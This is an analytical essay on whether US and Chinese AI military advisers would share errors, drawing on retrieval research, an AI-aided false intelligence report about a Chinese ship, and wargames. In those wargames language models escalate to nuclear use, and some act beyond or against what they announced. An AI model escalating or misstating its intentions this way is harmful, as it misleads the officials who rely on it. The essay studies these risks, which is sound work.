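The table holds the quality of the evidence fixed, but a sensible adviser would give better evidence more weight. If the variance of the evidence error is a quarter of the variance of the prior error, the most accurate adviser sets w at 0.2. With independent evidence, the correlation is then 0.16, and each adviser's error variance falls from 1 to 0.20. If the evidence error has four times the variance of the prior error, the best w is 0.8. The correlation is then 0.64, and the error variance falls only to 0.80. A model is therefore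 right to rely mostly on its prior when the evidence is poor, but its errors stay correlated with its rival's.

The sceptic's premise therefore holds under four conditions. At least one government must have relevant intelligence that is better than public knowledge. The system must find that intelligence. The intelligence must override the model's prior when the two conflict. Finally, any errors in the two sides' evidence must have different causes.

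### Do models follow the documents?

Researchers test whether a model will follow a document over its training by giving it text that contradicts what it learned, such as a passage stating that the capital of France is London. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models often kept to the memorised fact. It also describes evidence that whether they do so depends on how prominent the subject was in the pre-training text and how certain the passage sounds.

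Two factors could reduce the influence of classified intelligence on a model's answers. Newspapers and think tanks have written a great deal about Taiwan and the Chinese navy, so if familiarity with a subject strengthens a model's memorised answers, retrieved intelligence will be less likely to change them. Intelligence analysts also hedge, so if a model discounts cautious wording, a classified assessment made "with moderate confidence" could count for less than a confident newspaper column in the same search results.

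*Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that need different kinds of knowledge. Every model did worse when the correct answer contradicted what it had learned, except on tasks that required no knowledge of the world. A model needs almost no such knowledge to copy a ship's position out of a report, but it does need some to work out why the ship is there.

In the same experiments, contradictory passages misled models even when the task called for an answer from memory and the passages were only a distraction. Plausible passages misled them more than implausible ones. Documents can therefore move a model away from its prior, which counts against the sceptic. But a model presumably judges plausibility partly by what it already learned, and if so, the report that would correct a shared mistake is the one most likely to look wrong. *Task Matters* cautions that plausibility does not always predict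 which text a model will trust.

A defence ministry would like to set the weight w itself, but this seems difficult. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads, the components of a model that control how earlier words in the input affect the next one. Some heads seemed to promote the supplied text and others the memorised answer, which suggested that engineers could strengthen one kind or weaken the other. But in ParaConflict, a set of tests from 2025, heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the text and the memorised answer changed slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer the model reliably. The weight probably varies from one question to the next, and nobody at the ministry will know its value.

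Most of this research concerns flat contradictions about facts that have one right answer. Intelligence in a crisis is usually consistent with several explanations, and one document often contradicts another. A model can then accept every sentence it reads and still end up where it started, because the prior decides which explanation fits best. Suppose w is 0.5, but the model interprets ambiguous reports partly in the light of its prior:

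evidence error = 0.6 × prior error + 0.8 × independent error

The evidence error still has a variance of 1, but the adviser's total error is now 0.8 × prior error + 0.4 × independent error, so the prior error has twice the weight of the independent error. The correlation between the two advisers' errors rises from 0.40 to 0.64, and each adviser's error variance rises from 0.50 to 0.80. An official who checked the answer would see secret documents cited throughout and would probably conclude that it was based on them.

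### Does retrieval make models less alike?

Models make a wider range of claims when they retrieve text than when they rely on memory alone. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 models write about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 prompts for each topic. They split the replies into separate claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated an effective number of different claims, which accounts for how often each claim appears. This number averaged about 940 when a model worked from memory and about 1,600 when it was given passages from a web search.

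Wright and colleagues sorted the topics by country and found that retrieval helped more where the search results were themselves more varied, with a correlation of 0.73. A rich secret archive might therefore shift an AI adviser's answers far from what the model learned in training, while a few thin reports would hardly change them. Wright and colleagues also warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-generated text comes to dominate the databases. This could happen to an intelligence archive too, once analysts use models to write the reports that other models later retrieve.

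This supports the sceptic only indirectly. The study measured the range of claims, true or false, within each model's own replies, not how often two models made the same mistake. All the models also used the same web search, so the result does not show what would happen with two separate archives.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) provides clearer evidence of what happens when models share a selection of documents. Gun gave four models, including Google's Gemma and China's Qwen, passages from 15,600 annual reports by American companies. The models had to flag any report that stated a numerical limit in a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun selected the passages with fixed keyword rules, and they typically made up about 12 per cent of a document.

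Gun then changed one rule that all four models shared so that it also counted what the models had extracted from loan contracts attached to the reports. The share of reports that each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Someone judging accuracy by how often the models agreed would therefore have seen almost no change.

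To find out what all four models had missed, Gun had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the reports in full. About one in twenty of the reports in which all four had found no limit did contain one. Gun traced all 16 missed limits in the sample to rules the four shared, such as which passages the software selected or which kinds of clause the prompt asked for. None of the 16 was a clause that the four had been shown and told to record.

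Washington and Beijing will not share a database or a set of keyword rules. Gun's result can therefore be read as encouraging, because separate selection rules would produce separate omissions. Aitchison and colleagues found that Kimi's forecasts stayed close to GPT-5's, but they gave both models the same evidence. However, the two governments' archives can still have the same gap. Both are likely to contain much of what sensors record and little of what the rival's leaders say to each other in private. Where both archives have nothing, both AI advisers fall back on their priors.

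None of these studies measured how much giving models separate archives affects the correlation between their errors. To test this directly, researchers could choose forecasting questions about events after the models' training ended and split the relevant documents into two archives. They could then compare the error correlation between an American and a Chinese model when neither has documents, when both have the same archive, and when each has its own.

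### What both sides can read

The two sides' evidence is less independent if much of it is public. CSET examined more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One was for a tool to predict "the future direction" of certain types of events. Others were for AI to summarise foreign policy changes, laboratory research and think-tank reports.

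For finding ships, by contrast, the PLA made several requests for software to combine data from many sensors and track surface vessels, and many more for ways to detect submarines by sound. If these requests are representative, Beijing's adviser would have its own evidence about where the American fleet is, but would rely heavily on public text for what the American government might do.

CSET's collection may not be representative, because it leaves out classified documents and the PLA published these requests to attract commercial companies that had not worked with it before. A military is more likely to ask such companies for help with newspapers than with intercepted messages, so the collection probably makes the PLA look more dependent on public sources than it is. Many of the requests were also for small, short projects, and CSET could not tell whether they produced anything the PLA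 adopted.

American intelligence agencies also began with public material. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that ran on models from several commercial suppliers. It summarised unclassified information that was public or on sale, and answered questions about it. The Pentagon has since moved newer models onto classified networks, so American analysts can now use AI with classified material. They still use open sources too, so a wrong story in a major newspaper could reach the advisers in both capitals within the hour.

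The last column of the weighting table shows how much correlation such overlap can preserve. The two sides' data on ship positions can overlap too. Many PLA requests concerned normal traffic patterns in the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. Anyone can receive these signals, so a false one could mislead both sides unless their own radar or satellites exposed it.

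Deception usually makes rival governments' AI advice less correlated, because a forgery meant for one government gives its adviser an error that the other's does not share. The deceived government is then worse informed than if its adviser had retrieved nothing. Haver judges that the PLA is probably worried about foreign agencies using generative AI to plant convincing fakes, and adds that Chinese agencies could do the same.

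CSET adds that if the PLA uses AI to interpret world events from public data, Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals to Beijing in a crisis. An American president's speech would be one item among thousands in a search, and whether it counted as a serious warning would depend on how a model ranked and interpreted it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an AI tool that combined secret and public information nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it.

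Four people familiar with the episode described the plans to CNN, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages about them. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

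Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest retelling of what the tool did. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

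All CNN's sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. The accounts do not establish whether the system missed a relevant document, favoured the wrong one or misread the right one.

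No one has reported that a Chinese system also misidentified the cargo, and the ship's owners presumably knew what was on board. The episode therefore fits the sceptic's prediction that retrieval will give each government its own mistakes, though one case is not enough to measure a correlation. Independent errors still offer limited comfort, because Beijing's accurate knowledge of the cargo could have stopped the boarding only if Washington had asked for it and believed the answer. Chinese leaders might well have seen an armed raid on an innocent ship as a deliberate provocation.

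The second use of AI may be as important as the first. A chatbot's guess about a cargo is easy to doubt, but the same guess in the format of an official report looks as if a trained analyst has checked it. If the report had entered an archive before anyone caught the error, another model could have retrieved it and treated it as confirmation.

### Is the rival preparing to strike?

In a blockade, intelligence can settle part of this question. Satellites can show whether landing ships have left port, and intercepted radio traffic can reveal that a missile brigade has moved. This evidence is much better than anything in a model's pre-training, so w should be low. The two advisers' errors in estimating the opposing side's movements should then be close to independent, apart from any mistakes they take from the same public data.

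Intelligence about a rival's military movements seldom reveals their purpose. The rival's leaders may not have decided yet, and their orders may depend on what the other side does. Preparations for a bluff also look like preparations for an attack, because a bluff that looked different would not work. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence watched Egypt mass its army along the Suez Canal and still judged war unlikely. There are exceptions, such as the American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But without an unusually good source, an AI adviser has to estimate intentions from general ideas about how states behave, most of which it learned in pre-training.

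The overall judgement combines both parts. Suppose errors about movements and errors about intentions each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Between the two advisers, the movement errors correlate at 0.05 and the intention errors at 0.75, as in the last and first rows of the table. The combined errors then have a correlation of 0.40:

(0.05 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.40

Now suppose that both governments launch better satellites, which cut the variance of the movement errors to 0.1:

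(0.005 + 0.75) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.69

Each adviser's error variance has fallen from 2 to 1.1, but the correlation has gone up because the satellites removed only errors that the two sides did not share. So better secret intelligence does not always decorrelate the advice, even when it works perfectly.

Both sides' advisers could share an error about intentions that comes from history books. Historians have written much more about the warnings that governments ignored before surprise attacks than about the many times when armies prepared and then went home, so models that learned from these books might overestimate how often preparations lead to an attack. In the blockade, Beijing sees American bombers arriving in Guam and disperses its missile launchers in case of a strike. Washington's adviser retrieves American satellite images of the dispersal and warns that an attack is likely. Washington puts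 more aircraft on alert, and Beijing's adviser retrieves reports of the alert and gives the same warning. Both advisers make the same mistake even though every document is accurate and neither government has seen the other's.

One intercepted message, such as an order for launcher crews to fire only if fired upon, could break the sequence. But Washington's adviser would have to search for such an order, rank it above hundreds of photographs of moving launchers, and not dismiss it as a deception.

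## System prompts, assigned roles and objectives

The sceptic's fourth premise describes the easiest way to make two AI advisers differ, which is to give them different standing instructions. This requires no secret archive or further training. A page of instructions can give an adviser a role (it serves the American president), an objective (keep Taiwan's ports open) and a way of reasoning (list the risks before recommending anything). Such instructions can easily change what a model recommends, but they would usually have to change its assessment of the facts as well to make its errors less like those of the rival's adviser.

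### How an objective turns a forecast into advice

Suppose Washington must choose between sending merchant ships through the blockade under escort and accepting a compromise. It values success at 10, a fight at −10 and the compromise at 0. Sending the ships is the better choice only if the chance that China backs down is above a threshold:

threshold = (compromise − fight) ÷ (success − fight) = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5

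The true chance is 30 per cent, but the adviser estimates it at 70 per cent and recommends sending the ships. On average, this leaves Washington 4 points worse off than the compromise would. Beijing's adviser has the opposite objective but the same mistaken belief about threats. It recommends warning shots, which leave Beijing 4 points worse off if its values mirror Washington's.

Different objectives can, however, make one side's advice wrong and the other's right. If Beijing instructs its adviser to value a compromise at −6, the threshold for recommending warning shots drops to 0.2. Warning shots are then the right advice by Beijing's own standard, whether the chance that the Americans turn back is 30 per cent or 70. The false belief remains, but it no longer leads to the wrong recommendation. This supports the sceptic, since the two governments' errors in advice now differ. It does not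 make peace more likely, because Beijing still fires the warning shots.

### Crisis games with and without a set objective

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the players set their own agendas, they made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red some tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

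League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games comes from the objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference. They also don't report what Red's player predicted Blue would do. The new objective may have changed that forecast, making Blue seem more likely to give in, or it may have only made compromise less acceptable. Only a changed forecast would affect factual errors.

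Their first two versions contrast sharply with Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, making 21 in all. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, then chose its own from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies that figure to threats, but the paper also applies it to use. The only game without nuclear use was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself.

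The table shows how often each model reached a given level in its 14 games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's accident rule randomly escalated a less extreme move. While the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it went further than announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline. It used tactical weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

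Payne's instructions pushed the models towards escalation. In one scenario Payne told them that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further in a turn. They also discounted threats of a strategic strike until somebody had used a tactical weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The 95 per cent figure may therefore reflect the game as much as the models. League and Dawson set no goals in their first two versions and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They don't know which difference mattered.

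In Payne's games, models given the same briefing behaved differently, so the instructions can't fully explain their behaviour. Each model also played both sides and kept its style whichever state it led. The choice of model therefore seems to have mattered more than the assigned role in these games, which counts somewhat against a sceptic's expectation that different roles will make rival governments' AI advice diverge.

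The models' forecasts in Payne's study bear more directly on errors of fact. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next move by an average of 43 points on a scale that reaches 1,000, while Gemini overestimated by 55 and Claude was close to right on average. These averages don't show whether the models' errors rose and fell together, and Payne doesn't report that. But in games with deadlines, Claude and Gemini made a similar mistake by predicting GPT-5.2's next move from its earlier restraint. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration just before GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike, and Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Human players might have made the same inference, so this is only a hint of a flaw specific to the models.

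An older paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), describes an experiment in which five models of the time ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. All five showed some escalation. When the researchers deleted the nations' goals from the prompt for three of the models, average escalation did not change significantly, although GPT-3.5 took fewer violent and nuclear actions. This counts slightly against League and Dawson's explanation. However, the prompt still described the nations' past relations, which gave them many reasons for conflict, and all these models are now obsolete.

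### The training text as a rival explanation

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay for the national-security website War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war after limited use of nuclear weapons, or how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie call their explanation plausible but have not tested it.

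If objectives cause the escalation, each government can change its adviser's behaviour by rewriting a sentence in the prompt, and two governments that write different sentences may get quite different advice. If the training text causes it, both advisers tend to escalate before anyone writes an instruction. They would then share this error, at least where escalating is a mistake.

The two explanations are also compatible. If the training text describes many ways to win a dispute by coercion and few other ways, a model with no instruction to win might settle, while the same model told to win would recommend threats. League and Dawson's results fit this account as well as the one they propose. Their players also showed that training text can strongly outweigh a game's circumstances. In a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened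 before.

Rivera and colleagues' results suggest that later training matters too. They tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the fine-tuning that makes a model safer and better at following instructions. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, while the finished GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. The base model was erratic, so its choices don't cleanly measure what a model learns from its initial training text. But if that text alone produced the escalation, the two versions should have behaved more alike.

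Panda and Reddie argue, in part, that a model trained on governments' exaggerated threats might overestimate how ready any nuclear power is to carry them out. Both sides' advisers would then make the same error about the rival. Giving an adviser a new objective would not correct this factual error, and might only determine whether it led to caution or to a pre-emptive strike.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate some of these causes. Researchers would keep one model and one scenario fixed, and vary whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose moves from a list. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. To learn about correlated errors as well, researchers would need to record each player's forecast before its move, as Payne did, and repeat the runs with a Chinese model.

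### Instructions on how to reason

Short instructions about how to reason can greatly change a model's choices. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the eight-nation game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Each of their additions to the roughly 1,800-word prompt was under 50 words.

| Addition to the prompt | Average escalation score |
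|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| Think privately about balancing objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 |
| Think privately about strategies for de-escalation | 2.76 |

A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent, much less than an instruction to think about avoiding escalation did. Elbaum and Panter also lowered the setting that controls randomness in the model's choice of words, and this alone cut the score by nearly half.

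They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That may be fair for average escalation, although they tested only one model and did not check whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. The result gives the sceptic less support. The scores count actions, none of which has a correct answer. An instruction that makes a model calmer by about the same amount in every situation produces a level shift. Two governments that both fear an accidental war might also add much the same instruction.

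Kohli's tests, which did have an answer key, suggest that such instructions have little effect on which questions a model gets wrong. Neither rewording the prompt nor asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors noticeably less correlated. The test questions were about the meaning of sentences. A ministry could give its adviser more unusual instructions, such as to start every forecast from the outcomes of past blockades, which might change its errors more.

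### The country an adviser serves

In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) varied the country a model advises. They started with 400 scenarios that specialists had written about an unnamed Actor A and Actor B, and filled in the names of real countries to produce 66,473 questions. They put these to five American models, one French model and Alibaba's Qwen2, all from 2024.

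In scenarios with a choice between using force and not using it, Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Llama 3.1 recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The pattern mostly held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. The technical paper is more cautious than the CSIS summary, which attributed this pattern to all the models and included France. The paper says that the models often gave such advice, and France is not among the five countries it compares in detail.

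When the researchers added a threat of force as a middle choice, Gemini tended to pick it whichever country it was advising. This somewhat supports League and Dawson's suspicion that the moves a model is offered can affect how aggressive it looks.

The benchmark doesn't show whether a country's name changes a model's view of the facts. A model might recommend force to the United States because it expects the American navy to win, which could be correct. It might also have learned from its training text that the United States usually uses force. Jensen and colleagues asked only for recommendations, in English, and say there is no ground truth to score them against.

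Even if the tilt is a real bias, it does little to decorrelate the errors of two governments' advisers. An American official always asks on behalf of the United States and a Chinese official on behalf of China, so a constant tilt shifts all the answers each official gets by the same amount.

Assigning a role also seems to give a model a country's aims without its habits of thought. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game about an Arctic crisis in which an ordinary commercial AI system played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries. The institute reports that the system applied coherent pressure through economic coercion and deniable operations, but was weak at reproducing the psychology of Russia's leaders and the country's strategic culture. That fits the weak effect of national personas on models' values. If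 Beijing simply told an American-style model to serve China, it would probably get an adviser that pursued Chinese goals with American assumptions.

### One model with two clients

A role can still change a forecast in a way that a correlation conceals. Suppose Washington and Beijing give identical copies of one model the same documents, and each asks whether an escorted convoy would get through a Chinese blockade to Taiwan. The true chance is 50 per cent. Washington's copy estimates 70 per cent. Beijing's copy estimates 30 per cent, which gives the blockade a 70 per cent chance of holding. Each copy overrates the state it serves. This is a role-relative error, meaning one that depends on which side the model is advising.

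One copy overestimates the chance that the convoy gets through by 20 points, and the other underestimates it by 20 points. If their errors are equal and opposite like this on many questions, but vary in size, the correlation between them on this common scale is −1. Both copies have the same flaw, overconfidence in their own side, but a researcher who saw only that figure would conclude that their flaws were very different. If the errors are instead measured on the chance that each adviser's own side succeeds, both are +20 points in this example, and the correlation across questions is +1.

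The worry about threats has the same structure. If Washington's adviser expects Beijing to back down and Beijing's adviser expects Washington to, they give opposite answers to the question "Which side will back down?" Their errors then look unrelated or even opposed, although they come from one shared belief about threats.

A real model would probably have other errors too, such as a misjudgement of the American navy that it repeats to both clients. On the common scale,

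Washington's error = common error + role-relative error

Beijing's error = common error − role-relative error

If the two kinds of error are unrelated and there is no noise,

correlation = (common variance − role-relative variance) ÷ (common variance + role-relative variance)

The table sets the common variance at 1.

| Role-relative variance | Correlation of errors about America's chances | Correlation of errors about the adviser's own side |
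|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

In the third row, the correlation is zero on both scales, so two copies of the same model would look like independent advisers. Changing the scale therefore does not always reveal that they share a model. If the model overrates its client by the same amount on every question, that level shift will not show up in any correlation.

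Models overrate the side they are on, at least in debates. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models and had each side privately estimate its chance of winning after every speech. The average estimate rose from 73 per cent after the opening speeches to 83 per cent at the end. In 62 per cent of the debates, both sides finished by putting their own chance above 75 per cent, although the two chances cannot total more than 100 per cent. The DeepSeek and Qwen models were overconfident, as were the American ones.

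Prasad and Nguyen also ran almost the same thought experiment by having models debate copies of themselves. Although they told the models that the opponent was equally capable, the models' average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 64 per cent after the first speech to 75 per cent after the last. Adding a sentence to the prompt that put the chance at exactly 50 per cent removed most of the overconfidence, with estimates starting at 50 per cent and ending at 57. The models date from early 2025, and a debate is very different from a naval battle. A ministry also couldn't add the same sentence to its adviser's prompt, because nobody knows the true odds in a blockade.

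When one model serves both sides, the outcome depends on more than overconfidence. In Payne's games, Claude against Claude turned nuclear on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh, while GPT-5.2 against itself went on for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. The two games had different scenarios, so they are not a fair comparison of the models, but they suggest that two governments with the same adviser could get either a very fast crisis or a very slow one.

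### What should we do next?

In the blockade, officials on each side will want to know what terms to accept. Suppose 100 merchant ships a day would normally reach Taiwan. If the two navies fight, either all of the ships get through afterwards or none do, and the fight harms each government as much as a change of 15 ships a day in the other's favor would. An adviser whose objective is to keep the ports open should recommend any deal that lets through more ships than Washington could expect from fighting. An adviser whose objective is to keep them shut should recommend any deal that is better for Beijing than fighting.

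If each side's true chance of winning is 50 per cent, fighting is worth 35 ships a day to Washington (50 − 15). By the same calculation, Beijing should accept any deal that stops at least 35 ships a day, and so lets through no more than 65. The table shows how mistaken forecasts change these limits.

| Advisers' forecasts | Fewest ships Washington accepts | Most ships Beijing accepts | Possible deals |
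|---|---|---|---|
| Both give each side 50% | 35 | 65 | 35 to 65 |
| Both give America 70% | 55 | 85 | 55 to 85 |
| Each gives its own side 70% | 55 | 45 | None |

When both advisers overrate America, their errors match perfectly and a deal is as easy to find as before, though on worse terms for Beijing. Their errors are opposite on the common scale if each overrates its own side, and no deal is possible. So the sceptic could be right that the correlation is low on this question, and the low correlation could be a sign of danger.

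Different objectives do not help here, because an adviser instructed to "keep the ports open" and one instructed to "keep the ports shut" are both being instructed to prevail. League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons after only one side received such an objective, and in a real blockade both governments would probably write one. An instruction to consider de-escalation might make each adviser recommend softer terms, but it would not necessarily correct the forecast that made the terms too hard.

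Officials could test for this flaw without knowing how a fight would end. They would ask the model for their own side's chance of winning, then give it the rival's role in a new conversation and ask for the rival's chance. If one side must win, the two answers should add up to 100 per cent. If both are 70, the model has overrated the side it advises by an average of 20 points. The test would miss a mistake that the model repeats in both roles, such as one about the American navy.

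## What human leaders and analysts already share

The sceptic's fifth premise concerns the errors that human leaders and analysts already share. If officials in Washington and Beijing already misread the world in the same ways, even two nearly identical AI advisers could add little correlation between the governments' errors.

There are two arguments for this premise. The shared-education argument is that strategists in rival capitals have read the same books and studied the same wars, so their errors are already highly correlated. The repetition argument is that an AI adviser learned from the books that taught its users, so it makes mistakes they would have made anyway. Either could be true without the other. If American and Chinese officials make quite different mistakes and each side's adviser repeats those of its own officials, AI adds no shared mistakes, even though the two governments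 have few in common. If the officials already make the same mistakes, their advisers could still introduce new ones that both sides then share.

### How American ideas reached Moscow

In one well-documented Cold War case, strategic ideas passed between rivals. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the theory of nuclear arms control from a network of American scientists and strategists to the Soviet Union. The theory held that a country that fears losing its missiles to a first strike may fire them early. This seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not target Soviet missiles or even defend its own cities, which most American generals found odd.

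Scientists spread the ideas between the blocs. Two Americans presented a paper on missile defence at a 1964 Pugwash conference, where scientists from both blocs met, and a Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965. According to Adler, the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences incorporated the theory.

Adler also explains that theory had so much influence because nobody had fought a nuclear war, and leaders had to base their expectations partly on abstract models. If such a model is wrong, there is no experience to correct it, and any government that adopts it adopts the error too. Strategists thinking about a modern naval war over Taiwan are in much the same position.

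However, an idea that both sides share may still be correct, and signing a treaty does not prove that both sides believed the theory behind it. Adler lists other Soviet reasons for signing, including the American lead in technology and the hope of saving money. In the early 1960s, analysts at RAND, an American research institute, found that Soviet military planners took no interest in the technical approach to arms control.

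Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, also found different degrees of learning in the five areas he examined, which included the spread of nuclear weapons and the stability of the arms race. The US learned some things from the Soviets. For example, the US Air Force decided that keeping rail-mobile missiles in garrisons might be safe enough after it saw the Soviets do so. Nye also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who was sceptical that the Soviets had learned much.

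The American and Soviet militaries could also form similar expectations of a war without exchanging theories. According to the historian Holloway, planners on both sides in 1950 seem to have expected that American atomic bombing would fail to defeat the Soviet Union, and that a Soviet offensive would try to drive the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. Holloway calls the evidence fragmentary. The planners may have agreed because they correctly understood what each side's forces could do, rather than because they made the same error.

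*National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) describes Soviet officials who, by the mid-1950s, worried about a second German invasion, this time with nuclear artillery, while the Americans worried about a "nuclear Pearl Harbor". Each fear came from that country's own disaster of 1941. Both disasters were surprise attacks, so the memories of them, though otherwise unrelated, could have led both governments to overestimate the risk of another. Comparing only what the officials talked about would miss this possible shared bias.

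### Chinese classics and American wars

The case that rivals learn strategy separately looks stronger for China. Chinese sources name Sun Tzu, Karl Marx and Mao Zedong as the main influences on the country's strategic thought, according to *China Military Strategy Basic Concepts and Examples of its Use* (Thomas, 2014), while few American officers learn strategy from Marx.

*Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (Stevens, 2026) contrasts the Chinese classics with Clausewitz and Jomini, the nineteenth-century European writers who stressed destroying the enemy's army in battle. Sunzi ranks four ways of winning, from best to worst: upsetting the enemy's plans, breaking up his alliances, fighting in open battle, and attacking cities. In Stevens's view, Communist China has preferred to strike first, by surprise and with overwhelming strength, then withdraw once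 the enemy has learned a lesson.

Stevens himself weakens this contrast by finding Sunzi close to Basil Liddell Hart, a British writer who recommended striking where the enemy is weak. American officers read Sunzi too, which weakens it further. Metcalf (2016), in *New Perspectives on the Sunzi (Sun Tzu) from Contemporary Chinese Military Writings*, calls the study of Sunzi a staple of the American military's strategy courses. Stevens also accepts that outsiders can't establish how far the classics influence China's present leaders, although Xi Jinping has echoed Sunzi's opening line about the importance of war to the state.

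In *Cultural Realism* (1995), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston studied the Chinese classics and the Ming dynasty's wars with the Mongols. He found strategists who regarded conflict as normal, expected one side's gain to be the other's loss, and thought force worked well. Many European statesmen who had never read a Chinese classic would have agreed. People often cite Johnston for the view that countries have their own strategic cultures, meaning habits of thought about force that they take for granted, but these findings give sceptics of that view more support than those citations suggest.

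In *Caveat Emptor*, Johnston (2023) identifies several strategic cultures within China today. One sees conflict everywhere, one is ordinary power politics, and one expects trade and international institutions to keep conflict under control. He warns analysts against assuming that the other side thinks as they do, but also against assuming that it must be as different as possible. One of his examples of the second mistake is the American belief that the Chinese excel at deception and long-term planning. He points out that another country's dominant strategic culture may be similar to one's own.

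Rivalry may make governments more alike. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competing states copy the military methods of the most successful one, because those that don't will fall behind. China's current doctrine partly fits this pattern. Its main idea, system destruction warfare, is that modern war is a contest between whole military systems, each combining sensors, communications, command and weapons. The attacker wins by paralysing the enemy's system, for example by cutting its flow of information, without having to destroy its army.

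In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, Engstrom (2018) found the idea in hundreds of newspaper and journal articles and dozens of textbooks for Chinese officers. PLA writers describe a separate system for each type of campaign, including blockades, though much of this was still an aspiration in 2018. The teaching is distinctive, and a Chinese officer who has absorbed it would probably begin an assessment of the blockade with communications and radar, where an American might begin with ships.

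Chinese strategists developed the doctrine of systems confrontation by watching two decades of American operations. Freese (2025), in *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, now proposes that American officers learn it. Stevens reports that the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Gulf War of 1991 led China to issue new strategic guidelines. The US Army also rewrote its doctrine after studying the 1973 war.

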